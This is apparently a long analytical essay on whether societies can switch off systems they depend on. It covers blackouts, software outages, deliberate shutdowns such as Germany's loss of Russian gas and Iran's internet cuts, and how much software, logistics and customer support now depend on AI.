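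Official counts miss people who die because an ambulance came late or a nurse could not reach them. To estimate such deaths, epidemiologists compare the number of people who died with the number a statistical model predicts for the same days without a blackout. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain over three days, 4.2% more than expected. The range ran from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more, so the result is compatible with no effect. Of the 162 three-day periods they compared, eleven had a higher excess than this one.

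*Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over the same three days, with a range of 28 to 300, after accounting for temperature, holidays and the pandemic. Most were among women aged 85 and over. The study found no clear effect in Portugal. Over the full week, the estimate for Spain fell to 72, with a range that included zero. It may have fallen because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, or because the extra days added noise. The blackout probably killed more people in Spain than the official seven, possibly many more, but the evidence for any particular number is weak.

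Estimates of the blackout's economic cost to Spain differ by a factor of four. The Brussels Times' *Blackout cost Spain €400 million* (2025) reports CaixaBank Research's estimate of nearly €400 million. Catalan News' *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (2025) gives the government's upper limit of €800 million. Reuters' *Post blackout in Spain and Portugal, companies count the cost* (2025) reports the main business lobby's estimate of €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of annual GDP. A day is about 0.27% of a year, so even the lobby's figure is little more than a third of a day's output. That is roughly what a country would lose if most work stopped for an afternoon and resumed the next morning. Household spending fell by 34% on the day, but shoppers made up more than half of that within two days, according to CaixaBank Research. Some plants took longer to recover, and the lobby expected oil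 refineries to need a week or more.

### Two software failures

On 19 July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, its computer security program. Falcon expected 20 inputs but the update supplied 21, as Cybersecurity Dive explained. The mismatch made Falcon read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but by then more than eight million machines had crashed.

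Withdrawing the update did not fix computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Some organisations were working again within hours. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon to be back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). Meanwhile, hospitals cancelled operations, airlines grounded planes, and some American emergency call centres were out of action for several hours, according to Communications of the ACM. Shops that could not take cards went back to cash, according to ICT Career. The usual estimate of the loss is at least $10 billion. It appears in a software vendor's blog post, Messageware's *What Caused the CrowdStrike Outage*, and is best treated as a rough guess.

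The Cloud Security Alliance pointed out that the crashed computers made up less than 1% of all Windows machines. They mattered because they belonged to large organisations that many other people relied on, so counting computers would not have revealed Winner's "significant links". Spare computers did not help a hospital if they ran Falcon too.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power to other companies, had a different sort of failure in October 2025. It lasted from 11:48 pm Pacific time on the 19th to 2:20 pm the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). InfoQ (2025) reported that the cause was a defect in the automated system that manages the internet addresses of DynamoDB, an Amazon database, in the company's Northern Virginia region. Programs that needed the database could not find it. Other Amazon services also depended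 on DynamoDB, including the one that starts up new rented machines. The database's own errors lasted less than three hours, but further connection faults began at 5:30 am and continued into the afternoon.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that the messaging app Signal stopped working and the workplace services Slack and Zoom had trouble. The network-monitoring company Ookla received more than 17 million complaints, involving 3,500 organisations, according to *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions*. Complaints are a poor measure of harm, because someone who lost Signal for a morning could usually send a text message instead.

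Amazon's failure was a cascade, though mostly inside one company's systems. CrowdStrike's was hardly a cascade. Hospitals and airlines went down separately because both had bought the same product, and each could recover without waiting for the other. Organisations with no direct connection can therefore still stop within the same hour if they share a supplier, which suggests that Perrow was too optimistic when he took comfort from the isolated computer failures of January 2000.

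### Do people panic?

In the blackouts of 1965 and 2025, the electricity network halted almost at once across large regions. The breakdown claim is ambiguous about what "the whole" is. It fits these events if "the whole" means the electricity supply, but fits them poorly if it means the society that uses the electricity. Transport and much paid work stopped, but people kept treating patients, landing aircraft and directing traffic by whatever means they could find.

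After the 1965 blackout, the federal Office of Civil Defense asked the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University to send a team to New York to see how the police, fire and medical services had responded. Two sociologists at the university, Quarantelli and Dynes (1971), described what they called the myths of disaster, and the consequences of believing them, in *Images of Disaster Behavior*. The best-known myth is that people panic. Another is that they become dazed and helpless and wait for the authorities to rescue them.

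Researchers in this tradition define panic narrowly, as headlong flight by people who have stopped thinking about anyone else, and they have found it to be rare. It seems to require a sudden threat to life in a confined space, an exit that is still open, and no one nearby to help. A fire in a crowded nightclub can meet all these conditions, but a blackout seldom does. Someone stuck in a lift, for example, is in a confined space but has no open exit.

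The evidence comes mostly from fieldwork after real disasters. *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings* (Quarantelli, 1988) reports that by the late 1980s dozens of researchers in the United States, Canada, Japan and parts of western Europe had been doing this work for about three decades. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied German and Japanese cities after air raids, also found little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters* (Aguirre, 2025) reviewed research on emergency evacuations and again found it difficult to associate them with panic.

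Most of the field studies took place in the United States, however, and *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* advises caution about applying them to countries with different politics and economies. One small check comes from Spain, where the state polling institute, CIS, telephoned 1,752 people on the mainland within days of the 2025 blackout for its *Encuesta flash sobre el apagón eléctrico del 28 de abril*. Of these, 78% said they had not been afraid, and 88.2% rated the behaviour of the people around them as good or very good, as CIS reported in *88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout* (2025). People may have remembered the blackout more favourably once the power was back, and the survey could not include anyone who had died. Even so, the answers suggest that social order did not collapse.

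Officials who wrongly expect the public to panic may hold back information that people need, and 59.6% of the Spanish respondents thought their government had told them too little on the day. The same belief could also support the barrier claim, since officials who expect a blackout to cause riots will overestimate the harm of switching anything off.

But people who stay calm can still die from lack of oxygen. We can learn from research on panic how people treat one another when a system fails, but much less about how long they can manage without it.

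### When the batteries run down

All these failures were short. The blackouts were over within a day, and even CrowdStrike's slow repairs were nearly finished within ten days. In 1965 neighbouring networks were still running and could supply the electricity to restart power stations. People also improvised with limited supplies they already had, such as charged batteries and full fuel tanks. A portable oxygen machine lasts between two and eight hours on its battery, according to Castro-Delgado and colleagues, and a standard home machine has no battery at all. Someone defending Winner could fairly say that Spain's blackout ended too soon to test his argument.

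The means of improvising can also disappear over the years. The telephones that worked through most of the 1965 blackout had standby power. In Spain, fixed lines have become less dependable in a power cut as companies replace copper networks with optical fibre. The old radios were of little use to staff who had never learned to operate them. Every fallback in these cases was either left over from an earlier system or bought in advance. A society that gets rid of the leftovers without buying replacements will cope less well with the same blackout.

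Puerto Rico went without power for far longer after Hurricane Maria struck on 20 September 2017 and destroyed its electricity grid. It took more than 200 days to restore power to most residents, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*, and households went an average of 84 days without it, according to *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change*. A month after the storm, only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had their power back, and some struggled to provide basic care. Dialysis clinics, where machines clean kidney patients' blood, appear to have run short of generator fuel and clean water. Some had generators and water filters brought from the mainland.

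Puerto Rico's government first counted 64 deaths from Hurricane Maria. It had no procedure at the time for certifying deaths that a disaster had caused indirectly, and a study it later commissioned raised the figure to 2,975. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* recounts a review of the competing estimates that suggested between 3,000 and 3,500 deaths by early spring 2018. Other estimates range from 1,205, cited in *Many old people taking care of old people*, to 4,645. Puerto Rico had a little over three million people, so 2,975 deaths is about 900 per million. The higher of the two Spanish estimates is three to four per million.

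Not all of that difference is due to the loss of electricity. The storm also caused floods and landslides, damaged roads, and interrupted water and sanitation for about half the population. Some of these services would have failed without power anyway, but the death totals don't show how many people would have died from a long blackout alone. They are better evidence that people who cope well on the first evening may not be able to keep coping for months.

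Puerto Rican society did not freeze. Older people in rural areas looked after one another, medical staff kept treating patients in buildings without mains power, and many residents left for the mainland, which was itself a substitute for electricity at home. But even with outside help, these efforts did not prevent a great many deaths. A country too large to evacuate, or one whose neighbours had also lost power, could expect less help than Puerto Rico had.

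How long a failure lasts depends a good deal on whether anything is broken. In Spain most of the equipment was undamaged, and engineers took a night to restart it in the right order. In Puerto Rico engineers had to rebuild the grid. A government that shuts down a system on purpose can leave the equipment in place and restart it if the substitute turns out worse than expected, provided the government has kept the people who know how.

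## Have societies switched off systems they depended on?

An accidental blackout, however severe, can't show whether people would have been willing to cut the power themselves. Testing the barrier claim requires cases where people deliberately stopped a system, preferably when most people expected that to cause harm.

### The American sky in September 2001

On 11 September 2001, hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center in New York. At 9:26 am the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, banned all takeoffs, according to the aviation news service AIN (2007). Sixteen minutes later, staff at the FAA's command centre in Virginia learned from television that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney was on his first day as national operations manager. He ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport, according to the Rutgers Law Review.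 More than 4,500 were in the air. The National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021) calls this the first unplanned shutdown of US airspace.

Nobody had time to forecast the cost. Plans existed for grounding civil aircraft in a war, but there had been no publicly acknowledged field test since 1962, according to AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2007). Controllers sent some inbound overseas flights to Canada and turned others back. The aircraft over the United States still landed "without incident", according to the 9/11 Commission, as quoted in 911plus' *9/11/2001*.

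Air traffic is tightly coupled in one respect, since a plane can't wait in the air for long. But it has a safe resting state, with planes on the ground, and controllers and pilots land planes thousands of times a day. Sliney was asking them to do this routine task for all the planes at once.

Commercial flights resumed two days later. Congress soon voted the airlines up to $5 billion in compensation for the grounding and the drop in travel over the following months, so taxpayers bore a good part of the loss. Stranded passengers hired cars, took trains or waited, and most could manage a few days' delay. The closure is therefore good evidence that officials will stop an important service within minutes if continuing it looks more dangerous, but much weaker evidence that they would stop one people need every day.

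### Japan without its reactors

An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. By May 2012 Japan had shut down all its other reactors too. Reactors had supplied nearly 30% of the country's electricity. Japanese rules require each one to shut down for inspection roughly every 13 months, and after the accident the authorities did not let them restart as usual. Officials therefore never had to make a single decision to switch off the whole fleet, which they might have hesitated to do.

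Power companies burned more fossil fuel instead, and the government asked everybody to use less electricity. In the summer of 2011 it required large users around Tokyo and in the north-east to cut peak consumption by 15% from the previous summer, according to *Dynamic linear modeling of monthly electricity demand in Japan*. Apart from rolling power cuts around Tokyo just after the earthquake, the country avoided large blackouts.

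In July 2012, Japan nevertheless restarted two reactors at Ohi, which serve the region around Osaka, because it feared blackouts. The government expected the region to fall about 15% short of peak demand that summer, and the prime minister, Yoshihiko Noda, said that Japanese society could not survive with every reactor stopped. The two reactors were shut down again for inspection in September 2013, and Japan then managed without any nuclear power for almost two years. Noda's warning came close to stating the barrier claim, and it affected what happened. It turned out to be wrong, at least by 2014, when the country had had three years to arrange fuel imports and learn to save power.

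The more serious harm from stopping the reactors may have been deaths from cold, which hardly anybody was watching for. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) pointed out that imported fuel raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions, and that people who cut back on heating are more likely to die in cold weather. Because prices rose by different amounts across regions, they could separate the effect of price from other changes in Japan. They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28% of the population. They concluded that stopping the reactors had killed more people than the accident.

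*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) compared regions and periods with different electricity-saving targets. It found that the government's campaigns had significantly increased deaths, particularly on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. The news site Context reported the paper's estimate as about 7,710 extra deaths a year, mostly among people over 65. The paper attributes most of the fall in electricity use to something other than price. This challenges the earlier study's explanation, but not necessarily its finding about winter deaths, since people may respond to government appeals in summer and to large bills in winter.

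Both figures are estimates rather than counts of recorded deaths, and adding them together would be rash. If He and Tanaka are right, some of the deaths resulted from how Japan saved electricity, and exempting the elderly from the appeal to turn off air conditioning might have prevented many of them. About 1.25 million people die in Japan each year, so even the larger estimate adds only about 0.6%. That is too small an increase for any one hospital to notice, whereas everyone would have noticed the blackout that politicians were worried about.

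### Germany and Russian gas

Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 is the most useful of these cases, because industrialists and economists put their predictions on record beforehand. When Russia invaded Ukraine that February, Germany was buying 55% of its gas from Russia. The gas came by pipeline, and Germany had no terminal where ships could unload liquefied gas from elsewhere. Some people wanted Germany to stop buying Russian gas immediately.

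Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted output losses of 6% to 12%. The head of an industry-financed institute warned of 2.5 or 3 million more people out of work. *What If?* (Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) forecast a much smaller loss of 1% to 3% in the first year. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models.

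The forecasters reasoned from what the country spends on gas. Besides a model of 30 industries in 40 countries, they used an approximation simple enough to work out by hand:

$$\Delta\log E\approx\left(a+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta a\right)\Delta\log m$$

Here $E$ is total national spending, $m$ is the quantity of gas imported, and $a$ is the share of spending that goes on those imports, which was about 1.2%. If imports fall by 30% and gas becomes so expensive that its share quadruples to 4.8%, half the increase is 1.8 percentage points, and adding this to the original 1.2% makes the bracket 3%. The logarithm of 0.7 is about −0.36, and multiplying it by 3% gives a fall in national spending of about 1%.

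The result of this calculation depends mostly on how much the share changes. The share rises steeply if gas is hard to replace or if there is a bottleneck further down the supply chain. The approximation therefore accounts for knock-on effects without anyone having to trace them from factory to factory, but it relies on a guess about how far the share will rise.

*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that the German government kept buying Russian gas because it feared an economic catastrophe. Russia then cut the supply itself. It reduced the flow through the main pipeline to 40% in June 2022 and later to about 20%, and stopped it completely on 31 August.

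Germany's GDP still grew by almost 2% over 2022. It fell by 0.4% in the last quarter, when heating demand peaked, and then stagnated. Between July 2022 and March 2023 Germans used about 20% less gas than in previous years, with industry cutting its use by 26% and households by 17%. Some gas came from other countries, including American gas unloaded in the Netherlands. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but total industrial production fell only slightly. Firms that needed gas-intensive materials could import them.

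Some of Moll and colleagues worked on the original forecast, so they are assessing their own work. They also concede that actual GDP can't be compared directly with a forecast of the difference the cutoff would make, because nobody knows how Germany would have done with the gas. Even so, the gloomiest predictions were wrong. A 12% loss would mean that the economy had been on course to grow by about 12%, which it plainly was not. In *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, a comment invited by the journal, the economist Tarek Hassan (2023) agreed that the forecasters had been right. But he added that "good policy" was key, since their models assume that people still have a financial reason to save gas. Freezing the price might have led to a worse winter.

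The actual cutoff came months later than the proposed embargo, which gave Germany time to fill its gas stores. Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany could have managed without this extra gas. Its stores were about 65% full at the end of the winter, and would still have been about 25% full if Russian supplies had ended in March 2022. This assumes that people would have used the same amount of gas in both cases. A colder winter would have left less gas in storage, but on these figures an embargo would have been feasible, though uncomfortable.

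Moll and colleagues take seriously the possibility that lobbying explains why industry was so wrong, but they also offer a more charitable explanation, that managers were right about their own plants. A manager whose furnaces are useless without gas can easily assume that the whole economy works the same way. But customers can buy glass from abroad, and some glassmakers eventually switched their furnaces to oil. With no substitution, losing 20% of its gas would have cut Germany's output by 20%, but even a very low elasticity of substitution reduced the loss to 2.7% in the simplest version of the model. This matters for the barrier claim because the people a government consults about stopping a system usually run its most vulnerable parts.

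Households paid higher bills and lived in colder rooms, and taxpayers financed a support fund of up to €200 billion. European buyers outbid poorer countries for shiploads of liquefied gas, and Pakistan and Bangladesh both had power cuts. Germany's replacement gas came partly from supply that would otherwise have gone to other countries, and German GDP does not measure the harm to them.

Of all these cases, Germany best supports the barrier claim, because fear of a breakdown kept its government from deliberately stopping Russian gas imports. The same government did agree to European bans on Russian coal and most Russian oil, which it could replace more easily than gas. The fear about gas was also exaggerated.

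### Governments that cut off the internet

Internet shutdowns are much more common. In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025 for the campaign group Access Now, up from 304 the year before. Conflicts triggered 125 of them and protests triggered 64, and 75 continued into 2026. The count includes blocks on particular platforms and shutdowns limited to a single town. Almost all shutdowns in India are regional, according to the Internet Society (2026). Outsiders, rather than the country affected, imposed 18 of the 313.

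Iran went further, cutting the country off from the global internet on 8 January 2026 during mass protests, in a crackdown that killed thousands of people, according to a rights group. For about ten days the authorities also disrupted the National Information Network, the state's own domestic internet. *From War to Sovereignty* (2026), by the outage-measurement project IODA, calls this a rushed, "blunt force" reaction. Connections came back gradually in February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the authorities cut off the global internet again, for 88 days. For most of that time, access was at roughly 1% of its pre-war level, according to figures from the monitoring group NetBlocks, reported by SBS (2026).

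During the second shutdown, Iran's domestic network largely kept working. New Lines Magazine's *Iran's Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* describes how the state had been building it since the early 2010s, with local replacements for foreign video sites, search engines and messaging apps. This fallback mainly benefited the government. Banks and government offices could run on it while foreign sites were unreachable. Some officials and professionals had "white" SIM cards that usually still reached the global internet. From April, a scheme called Internet Pro also gave access to approved businesses, and mobile operators later sold temporary access to anyone who could afford it.

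An official of the Iran Chamber of Commerce put the direct losses from the internet blackout at $30 million to $40 million a day, according to Shafaq News' *Iran restores internet access after months of restrictions*. Over 88 days, that comes to between $2.6 billion and $3.5 billion, though war and sanctions were hurting the same businesses, and nobody can cleanly separate the damage. Many small traders sold through Instagram and Telegram because they could not afford to rent a shop. A programmer told Elwelly, Giles and McConaghy (2026), in *'Greetings after 88 days'*, that many of these traders had "lost everything during this blackout".

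President Masoud Pezeshkian ordered the reopening in late May, amid growing protests against the restrictions, but it was only partial. In early June, connections were still extremely slow and many platforms remained restricted, according to ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026).

Winner's argument holds only if officials put avoiding a breakdown ahead of every other reason. Iran's rulers cared more about staying in power, and they had protected their own services from the worst of the shutdown. This shows that a population's dependence on a system does not necessarily stop a government from switching it off, if the government itself can manage without it.

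### Britain's copper telephone lines

BT, Britain's former state telephone monopoly, has tried to close its old copper-based telephone service slowly and considerately, but has had more trouble than one might expect. It announced in 2017 that it would shut the service by the end of 2025 and carry calls over the internet instead. The equipment was ageing, and spare parts were getting harder to find. For most households, the change means plugging the phone into a different socket.

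It means more for the roughly 1.8 million people with telecare, usually a pendant or wristband with a button they can press for help if they fall. Some older alarms do not work reliably over a digital line. A copper line also carries power from the telephone exchange, so a simple phone keeps working in a power cut, but a digital phone stops when the household's router loses power unless there is a backup battery. Alarms failed for some people whom phone companies had moved to digital lines, and in late 2023 the companies agreed with the government to pause compulsory transfers. In May 2024, BT postponed the closure to January 2027.

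A small group of customers, many of them old and ill, thus helped to delay a national project by about a year. They had no power over the network, but the company and ministers could see what might happen to these customers and knew they would be blamed for it. This is a mild and reasonable form of Winner's barrier. The delay gave companies time to find the people with alarms, test the devices and hand out batteries. It did not commit anyone to running the copper network for ever, although phone customers ultimately pay for keeping two systems going.

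The replacement is still worse in a power cut. The regulator, Ofcom, requires companies to offer people who depend on their landline a way to call the emergency services for at least an hour during a cut. In the Iberian blackout of 2025, many people would have needed far longer.

### Speed, substitutes and who pays

| What stopped | Speed | Substitute | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US civil flights, 2001 | Hours | Cars, trains, waiting | Up to $5 billion in aid to airlines, including for later losses | Flights resumed within days |
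| Japan's reactors, from 2011 | 14 months | Imported fuel, using less power | Dearer electricity; disputed estimates of deaths, up to thousands a year | No large blackouts after the first weeks; some reactors later restarted |
| Russian gas to Germany, 2022 | About 11 weeks | Other gas, imported materials, using less | Output down by up to a fifth in energy-intensive industries; high bills | One-quarter contraction, then stagnation |
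| Iran's global internet, February to May 2026 | Hours | Domestic network; privileged or paid access | Perhaps $30–40 million a day | Partial reopening after 88 days |
| Britain's copper telephone service, from 2017 | About ten years | Digital phones with batteries | Two networks to run; some alarms failed | Closing date moved from 2025 to 2027 |

The speed of a shutdown matters less in this table than one might expect from economic theory. The closure of American airspace was the fastest and did little lasting damage, because it was also the shortest. Japan took more than a year to shut down its reactors, and thousands of people may have died as a result. A slower shutdown helps only if somebody uses the extra time to check that the substitute works for the most vulnerable people. Britain made this check only after some alarms had failed.

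Noda and Brudermüller both warned of something like the end of normal economic life, and both were badly wrong. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but both men assumed that people would carry on as before with less of what they needed, and people instead changed what they did. In Japan, officials worried about blackouts but also missed the danger to old people in hot flats. The error was therefore partly about the kind of harm, because people overestimated the risk of a sudden collapse, which was easy to picture, and gave too little thought to scattered harm in private homes.

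The barrier claim depends on what the person deciding stands to lose. Sliney would not have to pay the airlines' losses. Iran's officials kept their own connections. Scholz would have had to answer to voters for a recession he had chosen, but he could blame Vladimir Putin for one that Russia imposed. That is an understandable reason for a politician to wait, and it would have been just as strong if he had believed the lower forecast.

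### The stops that nobody ordered

This list of shutdowns is bound to make stopping a system look easier than it is, because it leaves out the systems that nobody dared to stop.

The best remedy is to count decisions, including decisions to carry on, such as Germany's refusal of a gas embargo, the restart at Ohi and BT's postponement. In all three cases, fear of harm delayed a stop or temporarily reversed it, but did not prevent the change permanently, although Germany escaped its dependence only because Russia acted first. These cases suggest that fear of harm is a real barrier, but that societies eventually overcome it when circumstances change or a substitute is ready.

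Even a longer list would leave out the systems that nobody has seriously proposed to stop. Most of these tell us little, because a system's survival supports the barrier claim only if there was a strong reason to stop it, and governments have no reason to switch off the water supply, for example. Fossil fuels as a whole may be the best example of a system that has survived despite such a reason. Governments have had strong reasons to give them up for decades, have the legal power to restrict them, and regularly cite energy security when they decline to. But cost and the hope that other countries will act first would also explain much of the delay, so this case does not settle the matter.

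A more serious difficulty is that most of these shutdowns removed one source of a service but left the service in place. Germans still had gas, the Japanese still had electricity, and people in Britain can still make phone calls. Similarly, when a company withdraws one AI model, its rivals' models remain on sale. Such cases can't show that a society would give up gas, electricity or telephones altogether.

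They do count against Winner's broader wording, though. He described a barrier to "any attempt to arrange things differently", and replacing a third of a country's electricity supply is surely such an attempt. His claim could still hold more narrowly, for stopping a whole service that people can't adequately replace.

Only two of the five cases come close to testing that claim. American officials stopped all civil flying, but only for days. Iran cut most of its people off from the global internet for almost three months, but those in charge kept a domestic network running and, in many cases, kept their own global access.

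In September 2026, Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if the satellite internet service Starlink spread widely, the state would no longer be able to cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the country's electricity instead, according to *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026). He may have meant this as a threat to discourage people from buying satellite dishes. Cutting the electricity would be much harder than cutting the internet, because ministries, banks and the police need electricity too, and generators would keep them going only as long as the fuel lasted.

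## How much do software, logistics and services depend on AI now?

In March 2026, fewer than 20% of American establishments used AI for any business function, according to Census Bureau survey data in Fortune (2026). By December, the magazine was citing a Census figure of 25% of businesses. Use among employees is wider but mostly occasional. In August 2026, the polling company Gallup found that 16% of American employees used AI in their jobs every day, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) had put daily use at 13% in February.

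AI adoption varies widely between industries. The HR Digest (2026), drawing on an earlier Gallup survey, reports adoption of 77% in technology, 64% in finance, 41% in health care and 33% in retail.

These figures all measure use, which is a poor guide to dependence. A company that has automated a single step, and no longer employs anyone who can do it by hand, might look like a light user in a survey but still come to a halt within an hour of losing AI. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* notes that AI seems to benefit individual tasks more than the wider systems of a workplace. If so, most organisations that lost AI today would slow down rather than stop.

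Customers may be able to switch to a rival's model within minutes if one company's model fails, but if all the models fail, people have to fall back on older programs or do the work themselves.

### Software

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, stated in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Its engineers are not typical, because Anthropic sells Claude as a programming tool and gets to use the best versions first. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes), according to the AI evaluation group METR (2026). A study by the analytics company GitClear, reported by LeadDev, covered AI assistance in general and put AI-assisted commits at a quarter of the total.

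If Claude stopped working tomorrow, most of the programs it has written would keep running, because a finished program doesn't need the tool that wrote it. Programs that call Claude every time they run, such as the chatbot on a shop's website, would fail immediately. The others would cause difficulty when someone had to repair or change their code without Claude's help.

Borg and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this directly in *Echoes of AI*, an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then extended the results without any AI. Extending AI-assisted code took about as long as extending code written without AI, and the resulting code was of similar quality. This is encouraging, but the program was small and a person had directed the work on every part of it, so the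 experiment is much weaker evidence about hundreds of thousands of lines that AI agents wrote and nobody has read closely.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compared commits by AI agents with human commits in the same public projects. Developers reversed Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, but reversed those of another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often. AI commits came just before bug fixes less often than chance would predict, so they don't seem to cause more faults than human code. 55.4% of Claude Code's commits contained words that suggest a bug fix, about a third more than the human rate. Keywords are a crude measure, but AI appears to do a good deal of the maintenance as well as the writing, and a team that lost it would have to take over both.

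Some of that work would be harder than it used to be. LeadDev reports that code duplication is 81% higher than before AI, and that programmers reuse shared code less. If the same faulty lines appear in five places, someone has to find and fix all five, which is tedious by hand. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) examined 7.8 million commits by developers working with Claude Code and found that these developers released software in a wider range of programming languages. The paper treats this as a gain in what they could produce rather than in what they knew. A developer who has released a program in an unfamiliar language may be unable to fix it alone.

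Experienced developers who know a project as a whole are best placed to step in, but AI may already be stretching them thin. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) studied open-source projects after the launch of Copilot, an earlier AI assistant. Core contributors wrote less code and reviewed more of other people's, across more projects. The paper reports a 42.9% fall in their commits relative to other contributors, but that figure comes from using the formula for an increase. The paper's coefficient implies a fall of about 30%.

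Human reviewers also limit how much AI adds. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that large gains in writing code had only partly reached released software. Four big app marketplaces gained a moderate number of new apps, but total app use did not rise. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so neither can easily make up for a lack of the other.

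The small gain in finished software might seem to imply that losing AI would do little harm. With an elasticity this low, that doesn't follow. Suppose AI accounts for a tenth of the value of everything that goes into a company's software. In the formula used earlier for missing inputs, an elasticity of 0.25 makes the inner exponent −3 and the outer one −1/3. If the company doubles its use of AI, output becomes

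$$\left[0.9+0.1\times 2^{-3}\right]^{-1/3}\approx 1.03$$

times normal, a gain of 3%. If it loses half its AI, output becomes

$$\left[0.9+0.1\times 0.5^{-3}\right]^{-1/3}\approx 0.84$$

times normal, a loss of 16%. The tenth is invented for illustration, and the formula again fails for a complete loss, since people wrote software without AI until a few years ago. It describes a company that has arranged its work around AI and has had no time to rearrange it. How long that would take depends largely on how many people who can program still work there.

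### Logistics

Logistics companies relied on forecasting and routing software long before they had language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The parcel company UPS plans its American drivers' rounds with a program called ORION. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland and colleagues, 2017) reports that ORION works out the order of stops for 55,000 drivers a day and was expected to save $300 million to $400 million a year.

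The saving is little more than half a per cent of UPS's 2016 revenue, which was about $61 billion. If ORION stopped and drivers could plan their own rounds, most parcels would still arrive, at slightly greater cost. But the saving is relative to drivers who knew how to plan a round. Drivers who have only ever followed ORION's routes would do worse, and a sudden failure in the week before Christmas would cost more per day than the average saving.

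In 2017, malware disabled the computers of the Danish shipping company Maersk and forced it back to manual work. No AI was involved, but Maersk lost its software for bookings and port gates, which a shipping line needs far more than it needs a chatbot. Employees kept most of the cargo moving with paper, spreadsheets and private messaging accounts. They knew what the computers had been doing and could do it themselves, though more slowly. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum the following January that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, and that the company's volumes had dropped by only 20% in the meantime. Maersk still lost up to $300 million.

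Language models now do some of the freight industry's paperwork. The American freight broker C.H. Robinson, which finds lorries for other companies' cargo, uses AI agents to read customers' emails, quote prices and enter orders. It reported in 2025 that the agents had performed millions of these tasks. If they failed for a morning, some quotes would be late, but loads already booked would still move. A failure lasting months would be more serious, because the company employs considerably fewer people than it did in 2022 and would have to hire.

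These examples suggest that freight depends heavily on software but, so far, only lightly on language models. The two are becoming harder to separate, though. Once a language model enters the orders, the older routing program gets its data from the model, so a fault in the model can stop the routing program.

### Customer support

In customer support, the loss from switching off AI depends on whether it helps employees or replaces them. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support workers whose employer had introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Those with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. During outages, workers who had been using it still dealt with customers faster than they had before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

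The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer chats in place of human staff, which it equated to the work of 700 full-time employees. If the assistant were switched off, Klarna could not immediately hire and train that many people. But a customer who can't reach support usually faces a late refund or an unanswered question and can try again the next day, so heavy reliance on AI does less harm here than it would in an emergency call centre.

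### Traders without ChatGPT

Stock exchanges record every trade, so economists can see what investors do when AI fails. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied outages of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* Eight major outages fell within American trading hours between February and August 2023 and lasted about two hours on average. Trading volume dropped by roughly 10% of its average level, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university. The drop began only about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies that had just published news.

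Chong compares this with an earlier finding that a power cut affecting 0.5% of American electricity customers reduced share turnover by 3% to 7% on its first full day. That power cut left 99.5% of customers with power, whereas the outages cut off ChatGPT's users in general, so the comparison does not show that traders need ChatGPT more than electricity.

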